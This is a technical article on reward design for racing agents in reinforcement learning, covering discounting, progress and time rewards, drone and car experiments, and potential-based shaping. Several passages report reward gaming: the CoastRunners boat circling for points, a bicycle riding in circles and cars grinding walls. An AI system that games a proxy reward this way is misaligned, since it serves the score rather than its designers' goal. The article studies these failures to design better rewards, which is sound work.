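At a given high γ, other policies may tie with the Blackwell-optimal one without being Blackwell-optimal themselves. Grand-Clément and Petrik address this with the "Blackwell discount factor", a threshold above which every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. They prove that it exists for every finite task and derive an upper bound for tasks whose rewards and probabilities are rational numbers. The threshold differs from task to task, so a setting such as 0.99 may be high enough on one track and too low on another. Setting γ as close to 1 as possible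 doesn't solve this, because limited numerical precision can make it impossible to separate policies that differ only slightly, according to *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021).

For racing, the exact agreement depends on several further assumptions:

- The designer wants the fastest repeating lap. In a single lap, the speed at the finish line is worth nothing afterwards, whereas in endless driving the car carries it into the next lap.
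- A crash must not earn free metres. If the simulator puts a crashed car back on the start line at once and lets it keep its progress, driver A can cover the first 100 metres, crash and repeat, for an average of 50 metres per second without ever finishing.
- The car must be able to continue after a crash. If a crash ends the drive for good, a driver who crashes once in a thousand laps has a long-run average of zero, the same as a parked car.

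Anything that happens only once, such as a slow first lap, also has no effect on average reward. It does affect which policies are Blackwell-optimal, because those policies maximise the discounted return from the start.

### Distance within a fixed time

A progress reward also gives the right optimum without discounting if the episode ends at the right time. Let T* be the shortest possible lap time, and suppose the reward is the distance the car covers in exactly T* seconds. The fastest lap covers L metres in that time. A car that covered more would have crossed the line before T*, which is impossible. The maximum is therefore L, and every policy that reaches it drives a fastest lap.

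This argument assumes that the same actions always produce the same drive. It also requires the designer to know T*, which the optimisation is supposed to find. If the limit is too short, the slower driver can rank first. After 4 seconds, driver A has covered 140 metres and B 137.5. They are level after 4.5 seconds, and after 6.5 seconds B has finished while A is still 10 metres short. If the limit is too long and distance stops counting at the line, all laps that finish in time tie. A designer could look for T* by shortening the limit until no drive covers the full lap.

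*Search-Based Task and Motion Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Ajanović, Regolin and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner for a car that drifts on gravel, and treats maximising distance within a fixed time horizon as equivalent to minimising lap time. By the argument above, the equivalence is exact when the horizon equals the best lap time. With a shorter horizon, the plan can give up a good position for the next corner to gain distance before the horizon ends, as the small model cars in the previous section did.

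Even with the right time limit, summed progress and lap time are certain to agree only on the best policy. They can still rank two slower policies differently, because one may lose most of its time near the end of the lap, after the limit has passed.

### Charging for time instead

Instead of rewarding distance, a designer can use the penalty of one point per time step. Its undiscounted total measures the lap time exactly. *Benchmarking Learning-Based Formula 1 Race Strategies* describes a strategy program whose undiscounted reward also matches its objective, the total race time. The program was still about 5 seconds slower than the optimum over 1.5 hours, but because the reward matched the objective, that gap came from the optimiser.

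Without randomness, the fastest lap still earns the highest return when the time penalty is discounted. For a lap of T steps, the discounted return is −(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), which falls as T rises. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a racing game with a different reward, one point at the finish and nothing before it. The discounted return is then γᵀ, which also falls as T rises, provided γ is below 1 so that finished laps don't all earn the same.

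Until the car first finishes a lap, every run gets the same time penalty, so the penalty can't guide learning. If a run lasts at most 1,000 steps, a car that never reaches the line scores −1,000 whether it stood still or nearly completed the lap.

In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters by training a simulated two-joint arm to move its fingertip to a target. They trained 30 policies with the time penalty and 30 with a distance reward, which was minus the distance to the target plus a point for each step inside it. The distance reward gave faster and steadier learning, but the policies trained on the time penalty reached the target about three times as fast on the easy version of the task and twice as fast on the hard one. On the hard version, they also scored higher on the distance reward than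 the policies trained on it. The distance-trained policies were therefore not optimal for their own reward, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the objective from that of the optimiser.

The time penalty worked only when the untrained arm reached the target often enough by chance. Vasan and colleagues suggest at least ten times in 20,000 steps. They used that rule to train four real robots from camera images within two to three hours. An untrained racing car is much less likely to finish a lap that often, because a lap requires a long series of correct decisions.

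A time penalty can also make failure score higher than success. If a crash ends the episode, a car that crashes after 5 steps scores −5, while one that completes a 400-step lap scores −400. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports this effect in programs that learn from demonstrations. In a task with several ways to end an episode, negative rewards produced shorter episodes but fewer successes.

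With a pure progress reward, a crash forfeits all reward for later progress. *SkyDreamer* (2025), a paper on drone racing, reports that adding crash penalties to this loss hindered learning and brought no benefit.

The way to fix a time penalty is to penalise the unfinished part of the task too. Vasan and colleagues keep counting steps after a time limit expires and add a penalty for each reset. An arm that times out three times at 100 steps, with a reset penalty of 20, and then succeeds in 25 steps scores −385. The off-road planner in *EVORA* (2023) instead penalises any plan that ends before the goal by the remaining distance divided by a default speed.

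The default speed has to be low enough that crashing doesn't improve a driver's total time. Suppose driver A crashes after the first 100 metres, 2 seconds into the lap. At a default speed of 40 metres per second, the remaining 100 metres add 2.5 seconds, for a total of 4.5 seconds, which beats the 6.5 seconds B takes without crashing. A's total is worse than B's only if the default speed is below about 22 metres per second.

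### Adding progress to a time penalty

Undiscounted progress rewards add up to the same total for every finished lap, so they can't rank laps on their own but are harmless when added to a time penalty. If every step earns Δs/v − Δt, that total is L/v, and the time terms still rank the laps correctly. The car also receives feedback at every step. This reward is the dashboard signal before Bári simplified it, and it is closely related to potential-based shaping, a general method that a later section covers.

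Kwiatkowski, Pettré and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning*, wanted simulated pedestrians to reach their goals using the least energy. At speed v, a pedestrian uses e_s + e_w·v² of energy per second per kilogram, with typical values of 2.23 for e_s and 1.26 for e_w. Over a fixed distance, the speed that uses the least energy is √(e_s/e_w), or about 1.33 metres per second. But with a discount factor of about 0.99, the best policy can be to stand still, because walking uses more energy now and the energy saved by arriving comes later, when it counts for less.

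They added a progress term of 2√(e_s·e_w)·v, which turns the reward per second into

−(√e_s − √e_w·v)²

This is zero at 1.33 metres per second, the speed that uses the least energy per metre, and negative at every other speed. A walker with a clear path therefore does best by always walking at that speed, whatever the discount factor. Without discounting, the progress terms also add up to the same total for everyone who walks straight to the goal, so they don't change how those walkers rank by energy use.

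In a test with 40 walkers crossing a circle, the energy score, which included a penalty for unfinished walks, was 459.5 without the progress term and 67.1 with it (lower is better). In another test, walkers first learned to reach their goals with a different reward and were then rewarded on energy alone. They kept their performance if γ was 1, but went back to standing still with γ = 0.99 and no penalty for unfinished walks.

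### When lap times vary

So far, each policy has had one lap time. If chance affects the laps, a designer usually wants the shortest mean lap time, and the policy with the highest mean speed may not have it.

On a 4,800-metre track, a steady driver always takes 80 seconds per lap, while an erratic driver takes 60 or 104 seconds with equal probability, for a mean of 82. The steady driver averages 60 metres per second. The erratic driver averages 80 metres per second on a good lap and 46.2 on a bad one, for a mean of 63.1. The erratic driver therefore has a higher mean speed despite a longer mean lap time. This happens because speed is distance divided by time, so going from 80 seconds to 60 raises speed by 20 metres per second, while going from 80 to 104 lowers it by only 13.8.

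The fixed time limit fails for this reason. If both drivers have 80 seconds and distance still counts after the finish line, the steady driver covers 4,800 metres. The erratic driver covers about 4,877 on average, because a good run gains more metres than a bad run loses.

The problem does not arise if the drivers keep lapping forever and their lap times are independent. Slow laps take up more of the total time than fast ones, so the long-run speed is the track length divided by the mean lap time. That is 60 metres per second for the steady driver and 58.5 for the erratic one, so the steady driver correctly ranks first. An undiscounted penalty of 1 per time step also ranks them correctly, since its expected total is minus the mean number of steps.

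Discounting can reverse the order again. When the finish reward is worth e^(−bT), finishing early raises it more than finishing late by the same amount lowers it. The erratic driver has the higher expected reward once b exceeds about 0.008 per second, far below the 0.2 in the racing example above. The discounted time penalty has the same defect because its return also depends on e^(−bT).

When crashes are possible, a policy may trade safety for speed. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses this trade-off for language models, where the aim is a correct answer of the shortest possible length. If only success is rewarded, a Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest possible success rate and, among policies with that rate, the shortest mean length. At lower discount factors, a faster policy can earn a higher discounted return even if it fails more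 often.

Under a fixed time limit, the right amount of risk also depends on the time left. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) illustrates this with a car in a queue, which earns one point if it reaches its exit in time. At each step, staying in the queue has a 50 per cent chance of moving the car forward one place. Overtaking has an 80 per cent chance, but also a 10 per cent risk of a collision that ends the episode. When the car is one place from the exit with one step left, it should overtake. With two steps left, it should first stay in the queue and overtake only if it hasn't moved. This gets it to the exit 90 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent if it tries to overtake first. The program can learn this only if its state includes the remaining time.

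## What racing experiments show about the distance proxy

The examples so far used invented drivers with known lap times, so it was clear whether a reward ranked them correctly. An experiment shows only the policy that training produced. If that policy is slow, the proxy may favour slow driving, the optimiser may have missed a better policy, or the simulator may differ from the real vehicle. Most racing experiments can identify at most one of these causes.

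### Lap times against people and against a computed limit

Fuchs and colleagues trained policies in Gran Turismo Sport, a racing game with realistic physics, and rewarded them for progress along the centre line. They compared the results with the personal best laps of tens of thousands of human players. Settings A and B use the same track with different cars, and setting C uses A's car on a harder track.

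| Setting | Learned policy | Fastest human | Median human | Game's built-in driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1:15.913 | 1:16.062 | 1:22.300 | 1:26.899 |
| B | 1:39.408 | 1:39.445 | 1:47.259 | 1:52.075 |
| C | 2:06.701 | 2:07.319 | 2:13.980 | 2:14.252 |

The learned policies beat every human player, by 0.15, 0.04 and 0.62 seconds, which rules out a large failure of any kind. But the comparison doesn't include a computed minimum lap time, so the remaining regret is unknown.

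The optimiser seems to have been reliable. Three training runs from different random networks all beat the fastest human lap in setting A after 56 to 73 hours, and starting from a policy that imitated human drivers did not improve the final result. The set-up also avoided most of the distortion that discounted progress causes near a finish line, because cars started at points spread around the track and drove for 100 seconds, ending their runs in many different places. The lap time for setting A came from the second of two consecutive laps.

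Fuchs and colleagues trained and tested in the same game, so no mismatch between training and testing slowed the car. They then introduced a mismatch by changing the conditions for the finished setting A policy without retraining it. A delay of 20 milliseconds before each command made little difference. A delay of 50 milliseconds added 0.3 seconds per lap, twice the policy's lead over the fastest human. At 100 milliseconds, the car braked too late for the sharpest curve and lost 1.4 seconds. With less grip, it touched the outer edge in the three sharpest curves. On the track from setting C, it got stuck in the hairpin. The reward had not changed, so these losses came from the mismatch.

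In their 2021 drone experiments, Song and colleagues compared the flight times of learned policies with a near-optimal time for each track. The near-optimal time came from a trajectory optimiser that minimises flight time directly, using a full model of the drone and hours of computation.

| Track | Learned policy | Computed near-limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaPilot | 8.14 s | 8.06 s | 1.0% |
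| Split-S | 6.50 s | 6.18 s | 5.2% |
| AirSim | 11.82 s | 11.40 s | 3.7% |

The gap measures the effect of rewarding progress instead of time only if training found the proxy's best policy. The training method improves a neural network by many small steps, which does not guarantee finding that policy. The proxy's best policy could be faster or slower than the learned one.

In another test, they trained the AlphaPilot policy with the same reward but with one, two or three upcoming gates visible, and the lap times were 8.20, 8.14 and 8.16 seconds. The spread of 0.06 seconds is almost as large as the 0.08-second gap on that track.

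Besides progress, the reward included a penalty for crashes, a penalty for fast rotation early in training and, in some runs, a safety term that penalised passing close to a gate's edge. On a version of AlphaPilot with randomly displaced gates, adding the safety term cut the crash rate from 2.5 per cent to 0.8 or 0.6 per cent, depending on the setting. It also raised the lap time on the original layout from 8.32 seconds to 8.42 or 8.48. These terms sacrifice some speed for reliability, so some of the gap may be deliberate.

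Scoring the near-limit flight with the proxy reward, as one can do with any known faster policy, would help to separate the causes.

### Grinding along walls and circling for points

Before their policies set records in Gran Turismo Sport, Fuchs and colleagues found that cars rewarded only for progress did not brake for sharp curves and ground along the walls instead. A fixed penalty for touching a wall did not solve the problem. Depending on its size, the penalty either had no effect or made the cars brake to a standstill to avoid any contact.

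The penalty that worked was proportional to the square of the car's speed, and so to its kinetic energy. Contact at 40 metres per second incurs 16 times the penalty of contact at 10. A car can therefore greatly reduce the penalty by slowing down, without having to stop.

Fuchs and colleagues attribute the grinding to discounting, which weakens the incentive to brake. Their discount factors were 0.98 and 0.982 with ten decisions per second, so the discount rate b was about 0.2 per second. An invented example shows that discounting at this rate can make grinding the higher-scoring choice.

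Suppose a car is travelling at 50 metres per second, 105 metres from a half-turn with a radius of 40 metres. One driver brakes for three seconds and takes the 126-metre turn at 20 metres per second. Another stays at 50 until the turn, hits the wall and scrapes round at 16. The driver who brakes leaves the turn 0.67 seconds earlier, and both then continue at 40 metres per second forever.

| Discount rate b (per second) | Discounted progress with braking | Discounted progress with scraping |
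|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 152.8 | 154.7 |
| 0.05 | 694 | 680 |

At the higher rate, the metres gained before the turn outweigh the time lost in it. The grinding may therefore have been a fault of the proxy, in which case a better optimiser would have learned to grind more skilfully. Training with a higher discount factor and no wall penalty would test this explanation. But Fuchs and colleagues had a reason to discount, because discounting makes the reward signal less variable and easier to learn from.

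*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, describes a clearer case of a bad proxy in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress around the course, and the OpenAI team used the score as the reward. Their program found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and travelled the wrong way. It did not finish the race, but its score was on average about 20 per cent higher than human players' scores.

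People who completed the course did better by the true objective but scored lower than the agent, so the cause was the proxy, which ranked the two ways of playing in the wrong order. Clark and Amodei add that circling earned more than completing the course in the normal way could, so no improvement to the optimiser would have made the agent finish the race.

A progress reward does not have this flaw because, without discounting, the rewards over each full circle add up to zero. With targets, the boat loses no points when it turns back, and it scores again each time a target reappears. Rewarding movement towards a goal without penalising movement away from it also lets an agent collect reward by circling, and a simulated bicycle rewarded this way learned to ride in circles.

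### When the model of the vehicle is wrong

In a 2023 study, Song and colleagues compared three drone controllers on one track, each with a different substitute for flight time. Trajectory tracking starts from a precomputed time-optimal flight and penalises the drone for deviating from its planned state at each moment. Contouring control, described earlier, rewards progress along a path and penalises distance from it. The third controller was a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Its reward was gate progress, the reduction in distance to the centre of the next gate, with penalties for rotation and collisions.

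The team based all three on a simple model of the drone, then tested them in a simulation of that model, in a more realistic simulator with better aerodynamics, and on a real drone. The simulator tests used 50 starting positions. The table gives the mean lap time and the share of successful flights.

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Gate progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
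| Realistic simulator | no success | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | no success | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Trajectory tracking appears to have the strongest theoretical case of the proxies, because its reference flight solves the minimum-time problem for the simple model. It produced the fastest laps in the simple simulator, 0.22 seconds ahead of gate progress, but failed on more than half the flights there because the test included a control delay and random changes to thrust and drag. On the real drone it crashed immediately after launch. An earlier team had made tracking reliable on a real drone by planning with less thrust than the motors could deliver, but the lap then took 6.12 seconds.

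The controllers differed in both objective and optimiser, so these results alone do not show which made the difference. Song and colleagues therefore also used reinforcement learning to optimise the tracking objective. The learned policy followed the reference less closely than the conventional controller did. Both lapped in about 4.9 seconds in the simple simulator and failed in the realistic one, so changing the optimiser did not fix the problem.

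They then trained two policies with the same learning algorithm but different objectives, without randomising the physics. Both flew well in the simple simulator, but in the realistic one only the gate-progress policy passed every gate. The difference must therefore come from the objective and how well it tolerates an inaccurate model.

A time-optimal flight uses the available motor power at every moment, leaving little or none to correct an error. The reference also keeps moving when the drone falls behind. The drone may then reduce its penalty by cutting a corner, even if that means missing a gate. Rewarding gate progress sets no timetable, so a drone blown off course heads for the gate from its new position.

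Gate progress favours flights through the gate centres, as noted in the previous section, and this may have helped too. Song and colleagues observed that the gate-progress policy flew closer to the centres and left more room at the edges. That extra room can prevent a crash when a drone doesn't respond exactly as the model predicts.

The proxy that was closer to the ideal in theory did worse when the model was wrong. It was close to the ideal only for the simple model, but the designers wanted fast, complete laps from a real drone.

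A precomputed racing line can still be useful during training. Evans, Engelbrecht and Jordaan (2023), in *High-speed Autonomous Racing using Trajectory-aided Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared two rewards for simulated one-tenth-scale cars on four tracks. The baseline rewarded speed in the direction of the track and penalised distance from the centre line, so it was close to a progress reward. The alternative rewarded steering and speed similar to those of a conventional controller that follows the optimal line. At high speeds, cars trained on the alternative completed significantly more laps, because they learned to slow down for corners. The cars were trained and tested in the same simulator, so an inaccurate model could not make the controller's choices misleading.

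### Why obstacles defeated a progress reward

Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, compared a progress reward with a sparser one on two small drone tracks, with and without obstacles. The sparse reward gave points for passing a gate and for completing a lap, but nothing for getting closer to a gate. They trained drones in simulation with each reward, and each test consisted of 50 attempts to fly three laps. The table gives the mean lap time and the share of attempts that completed all three laps.

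| Track | Progress reward | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lemniscate (figure of eight) | 4.76 s, 100% | 5.29 s, 100% |
| Lemniscate with obstacles | no laps, 0% | 5.72 s, 98% |
| Complex | 5.68 s, 98% | 6.42 s, 94% |
| Complex with obstacles | no laps, 0% | 10.08 s, 0% |

Without obstacles, the progress reward gave laps about 0.5 to 0.75 seconds faster. With obstacles, the drones trained on it could not complete a single lap. The sparse reward worked on the lemniscate but produced only a few isolated laps on the complex track.

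The obstacles forced the drones to move away from the next gate before they could reach it. Pasumarti and colleagues conclude that the problem was inherent in the progress reward, because it discourages a drone from moving away from the gate. Each step away does have a negative reward, but the drone regains that reward when it returns, so a completed detour loses nothing without discounting and only a little with moderate discounting.

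Suppose a drone hovers 3 metres from a gate and must back off by 1 metre to get round an obstacle. It flies at 5 metres per second and makes 50 decisions per second, so it covers 0.1 metres per step. Without discounting, the detour earns −1 for backing off and +4 for flying to the gate, a total of 3, the same as an unobstructed direct flight. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the detour earns 2.04, hovering earns nothing, and flying into an obstacle 1 metre ahead earns 0.96 before any crash penalty. Hovering would beat the detour only if γ were below about 0.94, and the rewards for later gates add to the detour's advantage.

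So unless the discounting was very heavy, the best policy under the progress reward should fly round the obstacle. More likely, training didn't find that policy. A drone that backs off slightly and then returns to where it was loses a little reward overall, because the penalty comes first and discounting shrinks the reward for returning. Only a complete detour earns more than waiting. A method that improves a policy through small changes can therefore settle on waiting in front of the obstacle, just as the greedy point in an earlier example stayed at the wall.

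The collision counts fit this explanation, though they do not prove it. On the lemniscate with obstacles, the drones trained on progress hit gates or obstacles 175 times in 50 attempts. On the complex track with obstacles, they hit nothing but completed no laps. The policies did not receive the obstacles' positions and had to infer them from the drone's own position, but the sparse policy managed this on the lemniscate, so the missing information is unlikely to be the whole reason for the failure.

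*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The drone senses obstacles with a depth camera. Its reward keeps the progress term, with a discount factor of 0.99, and adds a penalty that grows as the drone gets closer to an obstacle, along with terms for facing the next gate, passing it, avoiding crashes and flying smoothly.

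They also trained the drone in three stages. It first flew slowly on an empty track, then slowly among a few random obstacles, and finally at full speed among more obstacles. A penalty limited its speed until the last stage. The table shows the success rate over ten simulated trials on each of three tracks.

| Training | S-shaped | 3D circle | J-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 100% | 100% |
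| Without the obstacle penalty | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| Without the three stages | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The full method included progress in its reward and succeeded every time, so rewarding progress does not rule out detours. Training without the stages reduced the success rate to zero, and Sun and colleagues say that the policy had settled into a local optimum. Without the obstacle penalty, the drone still completed 37 per cent of its laps on average. Each track had only ten trials, but a gap between 0 and 100 per cent is hard to attribute to chance. These drones also had a camera, which those of Pasumarti and colleagues lacked.

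A drone could reduce the obstacle penalty by flying round a gate instead of through it, because the gate frame is also an obstacle. The team therefore had to balance the penalty against the reward for passing gates. On the real drone, the final policy completed all three trials on each track, but it cannot yet handle track layouts that were not in its training.

Staged training also helped in a quite different task. *Track-Guided Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Drifting with Minimum-Lap-Time Planning* describes a simulated car that learned to drift on a straight, then through hairpins and finally around a circuit. Without these stages, the same learning algorithm was still getting negative rewards after 350 episodes.

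The progress reward can thus make obstacle courses harder to learn even if its best policy is sound. The designer would have to change the objective if that policy were wrong, but a better order of training tasks may be enough if training is failing to find it.

### Rewarding the win

Pasumarti and colleagues instead trained two drones together and rewarded each one for beating the other. A drone received 10 points for passing a gate while in the lead, 5 for passing one while behind, and 50 for completing a lap first. It also received small penalties for crashing and for rotating violently.

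They then raced the resulting policy against the others in simulation, running 50 three-lap races for each pairing on each track. It won 91 per cent of its races on average. The progress-trained policy was at its best on tracks without obstacles, but the new policy still beat it there in all 50 races on the lemniscate and 42 of 50 on the complex track. Its lowest win rate was 62 per cent, against the sparse policy that had trained alone. Pasumarti and colleagues say that some opponents collided with it or flew erratically in ways it had not met in training.

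The sparse policy trained alone differed only in having no opponent, so competition must account for the improvement. A drone flying alone earns the same points for a gate no matter when it arrives, apart from discounting and the end of the episode. In a race, reaching the gate a fraction of a second after the opponent halves the points. As the opponent improves, a lap time that used to win no longer does, so the pressure to fly faster continues throughout training.

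Pasumarti and colleagues also trained a pair of drones on progress plus a reward for gaining distance on the opponent, but adding competition in this way did not have the same effect. This policy often did worse than the one trained on progress alone, and it still failed among obstacles. The researchers suggest that the two dense rewards were hard to balance.

However, winning a race and setting the fastest lap are different objectives. On the complex track, the competitive policy averaged 5.9 metres per second against an active opponent and 5.3 after the opponent crashed. It passed the final gate at 8.3 metres per second in the first case and 5.4 in the second. Slowing down makes sense once nobody can take the lead, but it would waste time in a time trial. In one real race, the leading drone took a wide line into a gate and forced its opponent into the frame, which would not help a drone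 flying alone.

The competitive policy also transferred better to real drones. Its average speed on the real lemniscate differed from the simulated value by 0.43 metres per second, compared with 0.76 for the progress policy, and it crashed less often. It was the only policy to complete the real lemniscate with obstacles. Each pairing raced only three times on real drones, and the competitive policy drew all three races against the drone trained on progress and overtaking. It crashed in each race, twice while clearly ahead, because training against one opponent had not prepared it for another that flew badly.

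### Racing rewards in 2026

Racing drones can now beat champion pilots without external cameras or computers. In June 2022, the gate-progress policy of Song and colleagues beat three professional pilots in time trials, but it relied on cameras around the hall to track the drone's position. In April 2025, a team from Delft University of Technology won a race in Abu Dhabi with a drone that carried a single camera and did all its computing on board. It completed two laps of an 11-gate track in 16.56 seconds and beat three human world champions in the knockout rounds. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and the rewards used to train it.

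Bahnam and colleagues trained six networks for the competition and named each after its best time in whole seconds, from M16 to M23. Five were trained with a reward for gate progress, which the team describes as widely used in drone racing. The team capped this reward at each step, so a drone earned no extra reward for progress faster than a chosen speed. The cap was 10 metres per second for the two slowest networks. It deliberately makes the proxy track lap time less closely to make flying safer. M23 completed 88 per cent of its 43 flights.

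The team produced the fastest network, M16, by taking M17, which had learned with a progress reward, and continuing its training with the progress weight set to zero. The only positive reward left was a bonus for each gate. This arrangement uses progress while the drone is learning to complete the course, then removes the biases of the progress reward once the gates provide enough feedback. But the team also changed the starting positions, the penalties and the amount of random variation in the simulated physics, so the change in reward may not fully explain the faster time.

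Other failures in Abu Dhabi had little to do with the choice between distance and time. M17 crashed on two of its seven flights because violent manoeuvres pushed the accelerometer past its limit and the drone lost track of its position. An early policy switched its motors between minimum and maximum so often that they overheated, so the team penalised large changes in the motor commands. In a four-drone race, the Delft drone was more than twice as fast as the slowest drones but had no way to avoid them. It flew into one while trying to lap it and came third.

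## Reward changes that provably keep the best policy

A progress reward gives a learner feedback at every step, but it can also change which way of driving scores highest. A 1999 theorem describes a kind of extra reward that gives this feedback without changing the best policy. The theorem also explains a well-known failure involving a bicycle.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

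Suppose the program earned one point for each metre the bicycle moved towards the goal. The near side of a circle with a 20-metre radius is 40 metres closer to the goal than the far side, so each lap would earn 40 points, and the bicycle could keep circling forever. If the program also lost one point for each metre the bicycle moved away from the goal, each lap would earn zero points in total.

A shaping reward is an extra reward that the designer adds to the true reward during training to guide learning. The designer still judges the result by the true reward alone.

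### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to build a shaping reward that leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Whenever the program moves from s to s′, it receives the true reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor used in the return. This is potential-based shaping. The potential can be a good or a bad guess about which states are promising, and the theorem holds either way.

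The proof uses the same cancellation as the progress rewards, now with discounting. Over three steps, the shaping rewards add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

After T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows. Shaping therefore changes the return of every infinite run from s₀ by −Φ(s₀). This change is the same for every policy because no action can affect the starting state.

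The result covers every policy, not only the best one. The gaps between policies' returns stay the same, so their ranking does too, including ties. Near-optimal policies therefore remain near-optimal, as Klassen (2016) points out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the theorem.

### Four states and a goal

Klassen illustrates the theorem with four states in a row and a goal beyond the fourth. Moving between neighbouring states gives a reward of −1, and moving from the fourth state to the goal gives 100. Without discounting, a program that starts in the first state and goes straight to the goal earns 97.

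Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 points for each forward move between the four states. A forward move now earns 2 points and a backward move still loses 1. Stepping back and then forward again previously lost 2 points, but now it earns 1.

Alternatively, the designer can give the four states potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 0. A forward move still earns 2 points, but a backward move now loses 4. The move to the goal earns 100 − 9 = 91.

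| Route | True reward | With the forward bonus | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 97 |
| One step back on the way | 95 | 107 | 95 |
| Ten steps back on the way | 77 | 116 | 77 |

With the bonus, every extra loop adds a point, so the program can always score higher by delaying its arrival. With the potential, the totals match the true totals because the starting state has a potential of 0. Klassen gives the goal a potential of 9 instead. That adds 9 points to every run that reaches the goal, which is harmless here because there is only one goal.

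### What the converse says

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an additive term does not have the potential-based form, there is some choice of transition probabilities and true reward for which it changes the optimal policy. The term may still leave the optimal policy unchanged in the designer's actual task.

Suppose two routes lead from one junction to another, and the extra rewards add up to 5 points on the northern route and 3 on the southern. Without discounting, no potential could produce this difference, because extra rewards from a potential would add up to the same total on both routes. If the southern route's true reward is 1 point higher than the northern route's, the extra rewards make the northern route best. But if the southern route's true reward is 3 points higher, or the northern route's is higher, the best route stays the same.

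A designer who knows the task well may therefore be able to use other kinds of shaping safely. But *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that potential-based shaping remains the only safe additive change even when the designer has certain kinds of partial knowledge about the transitions.

### An exact repair for racing

For a racing car, the designer can start with a penalty of one point per time step, which measures lap time, and shape it with a potential of −k times the remaining distance d. The reward for each step is then

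−1 + k(dₜ − γdₜ₊₁)

The constant k sets how many points a metre is worth. As with the plain time penalty, the fastest lap on a predictable track has the highest return at any discount factor, as long as the true reward also makes crashing unattractive.

The two drivers on the 200-metre course show how this differs from an ordinary progress reward. Driver A covers the two halves in 2.0 and 5.0 seconds, and driver B in 2.5 and 4.0. Each time step lasts half a second, with γ = 0.9 and k = 1.

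| | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 7.0 s | 6.5 s |
| Ordinary progress reward | 128.7 | 123.9 |
| Distance shaping alone | 200 | 200 |
| Time penalty alone | −7.71 | −7.46 |
| Time penalty plus distance shaping | 192.29 | 192.54 |

Under the ordinary progress reward, the slower driver ranks first. The shaping term adds 200 points to both returns, so B's lead from the time penalty doesn't change.

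By itself, the shaping term ranks no policy above any other. Even a car that parks on the start line forever receives 200 − 0.9 × 200 = 20 points at every step, which discount to a total of 200. The ordinary progress reward does favour speed, but only because it departs from the potential-based form:

dₜ − dₜ₊₁ = (dₜ − γdₜ₊₁) − (1 − γ)dₜ₊₁

The first bracket is the shaping term, which cannot affect the ranking. The rest is a small penalty on the remaining distance, and this penalty creates the whole preference for speed.

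If there is no discounting and k is one divided by a reference speed, the repaired reward, measured in time steps, is the dashboard signal from which Bári derived the progress reward. The repaired reward's potential is then minus the time the car would need to finish at the reference speed.

The same method stops drone rewards from favouring particular routes through the gates. In the earlier example, a drone that crossed the first gate one metre to the inside earned 198 points instead of 200, because the reward ignored the jump in measured distance when the target changed. The designer can instead define the remaining distance as the distance to the next gate plus the lengths of all later legs, measured between gate centres, and use its negative as the potential. When the inside drone crosses the gate, its remaining distance falls from 101 metres to 99. The shaping reward includes those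 two metres, so every crossing point gives a total of 200. The state must record which gates the drone has passed, since otherwise the potential would not be a function of the state.

### Conditions that designers often miss

In endless tasks the potential must be bounded. Suppose a car can move forward or stand still at each step, with γ = 0.9, and the potential after n forward moves is (1/0.9)ⁿ. Moving forward earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × (1/0.9)ⁿ⁺¹ − (1/0.9)ⁿ = 0, so a car that always moves gets a total of 0. A car that never moves loses 0.1 at every step, for a discounted total of −1. The shaping favours moving because the potential grows as fast as the discounting shrinks it. Distance along a closed track never exceeds the lap length, so using it as the potential cannot cause this problem.

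If an episode ends, the potential of its last state matters. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, derives the return of an episode with N steps:

shaped return = true return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The starting potential is the same for every policy, but the program's actions can determine where the episode ends. In Grześ's example, a program chooses between two final states. One has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The program compares 1000γ with 100 + 10γ, so it picks the wrong final state whenever γ is above 10/99 (about 0.1), as it nearly always is in practice.

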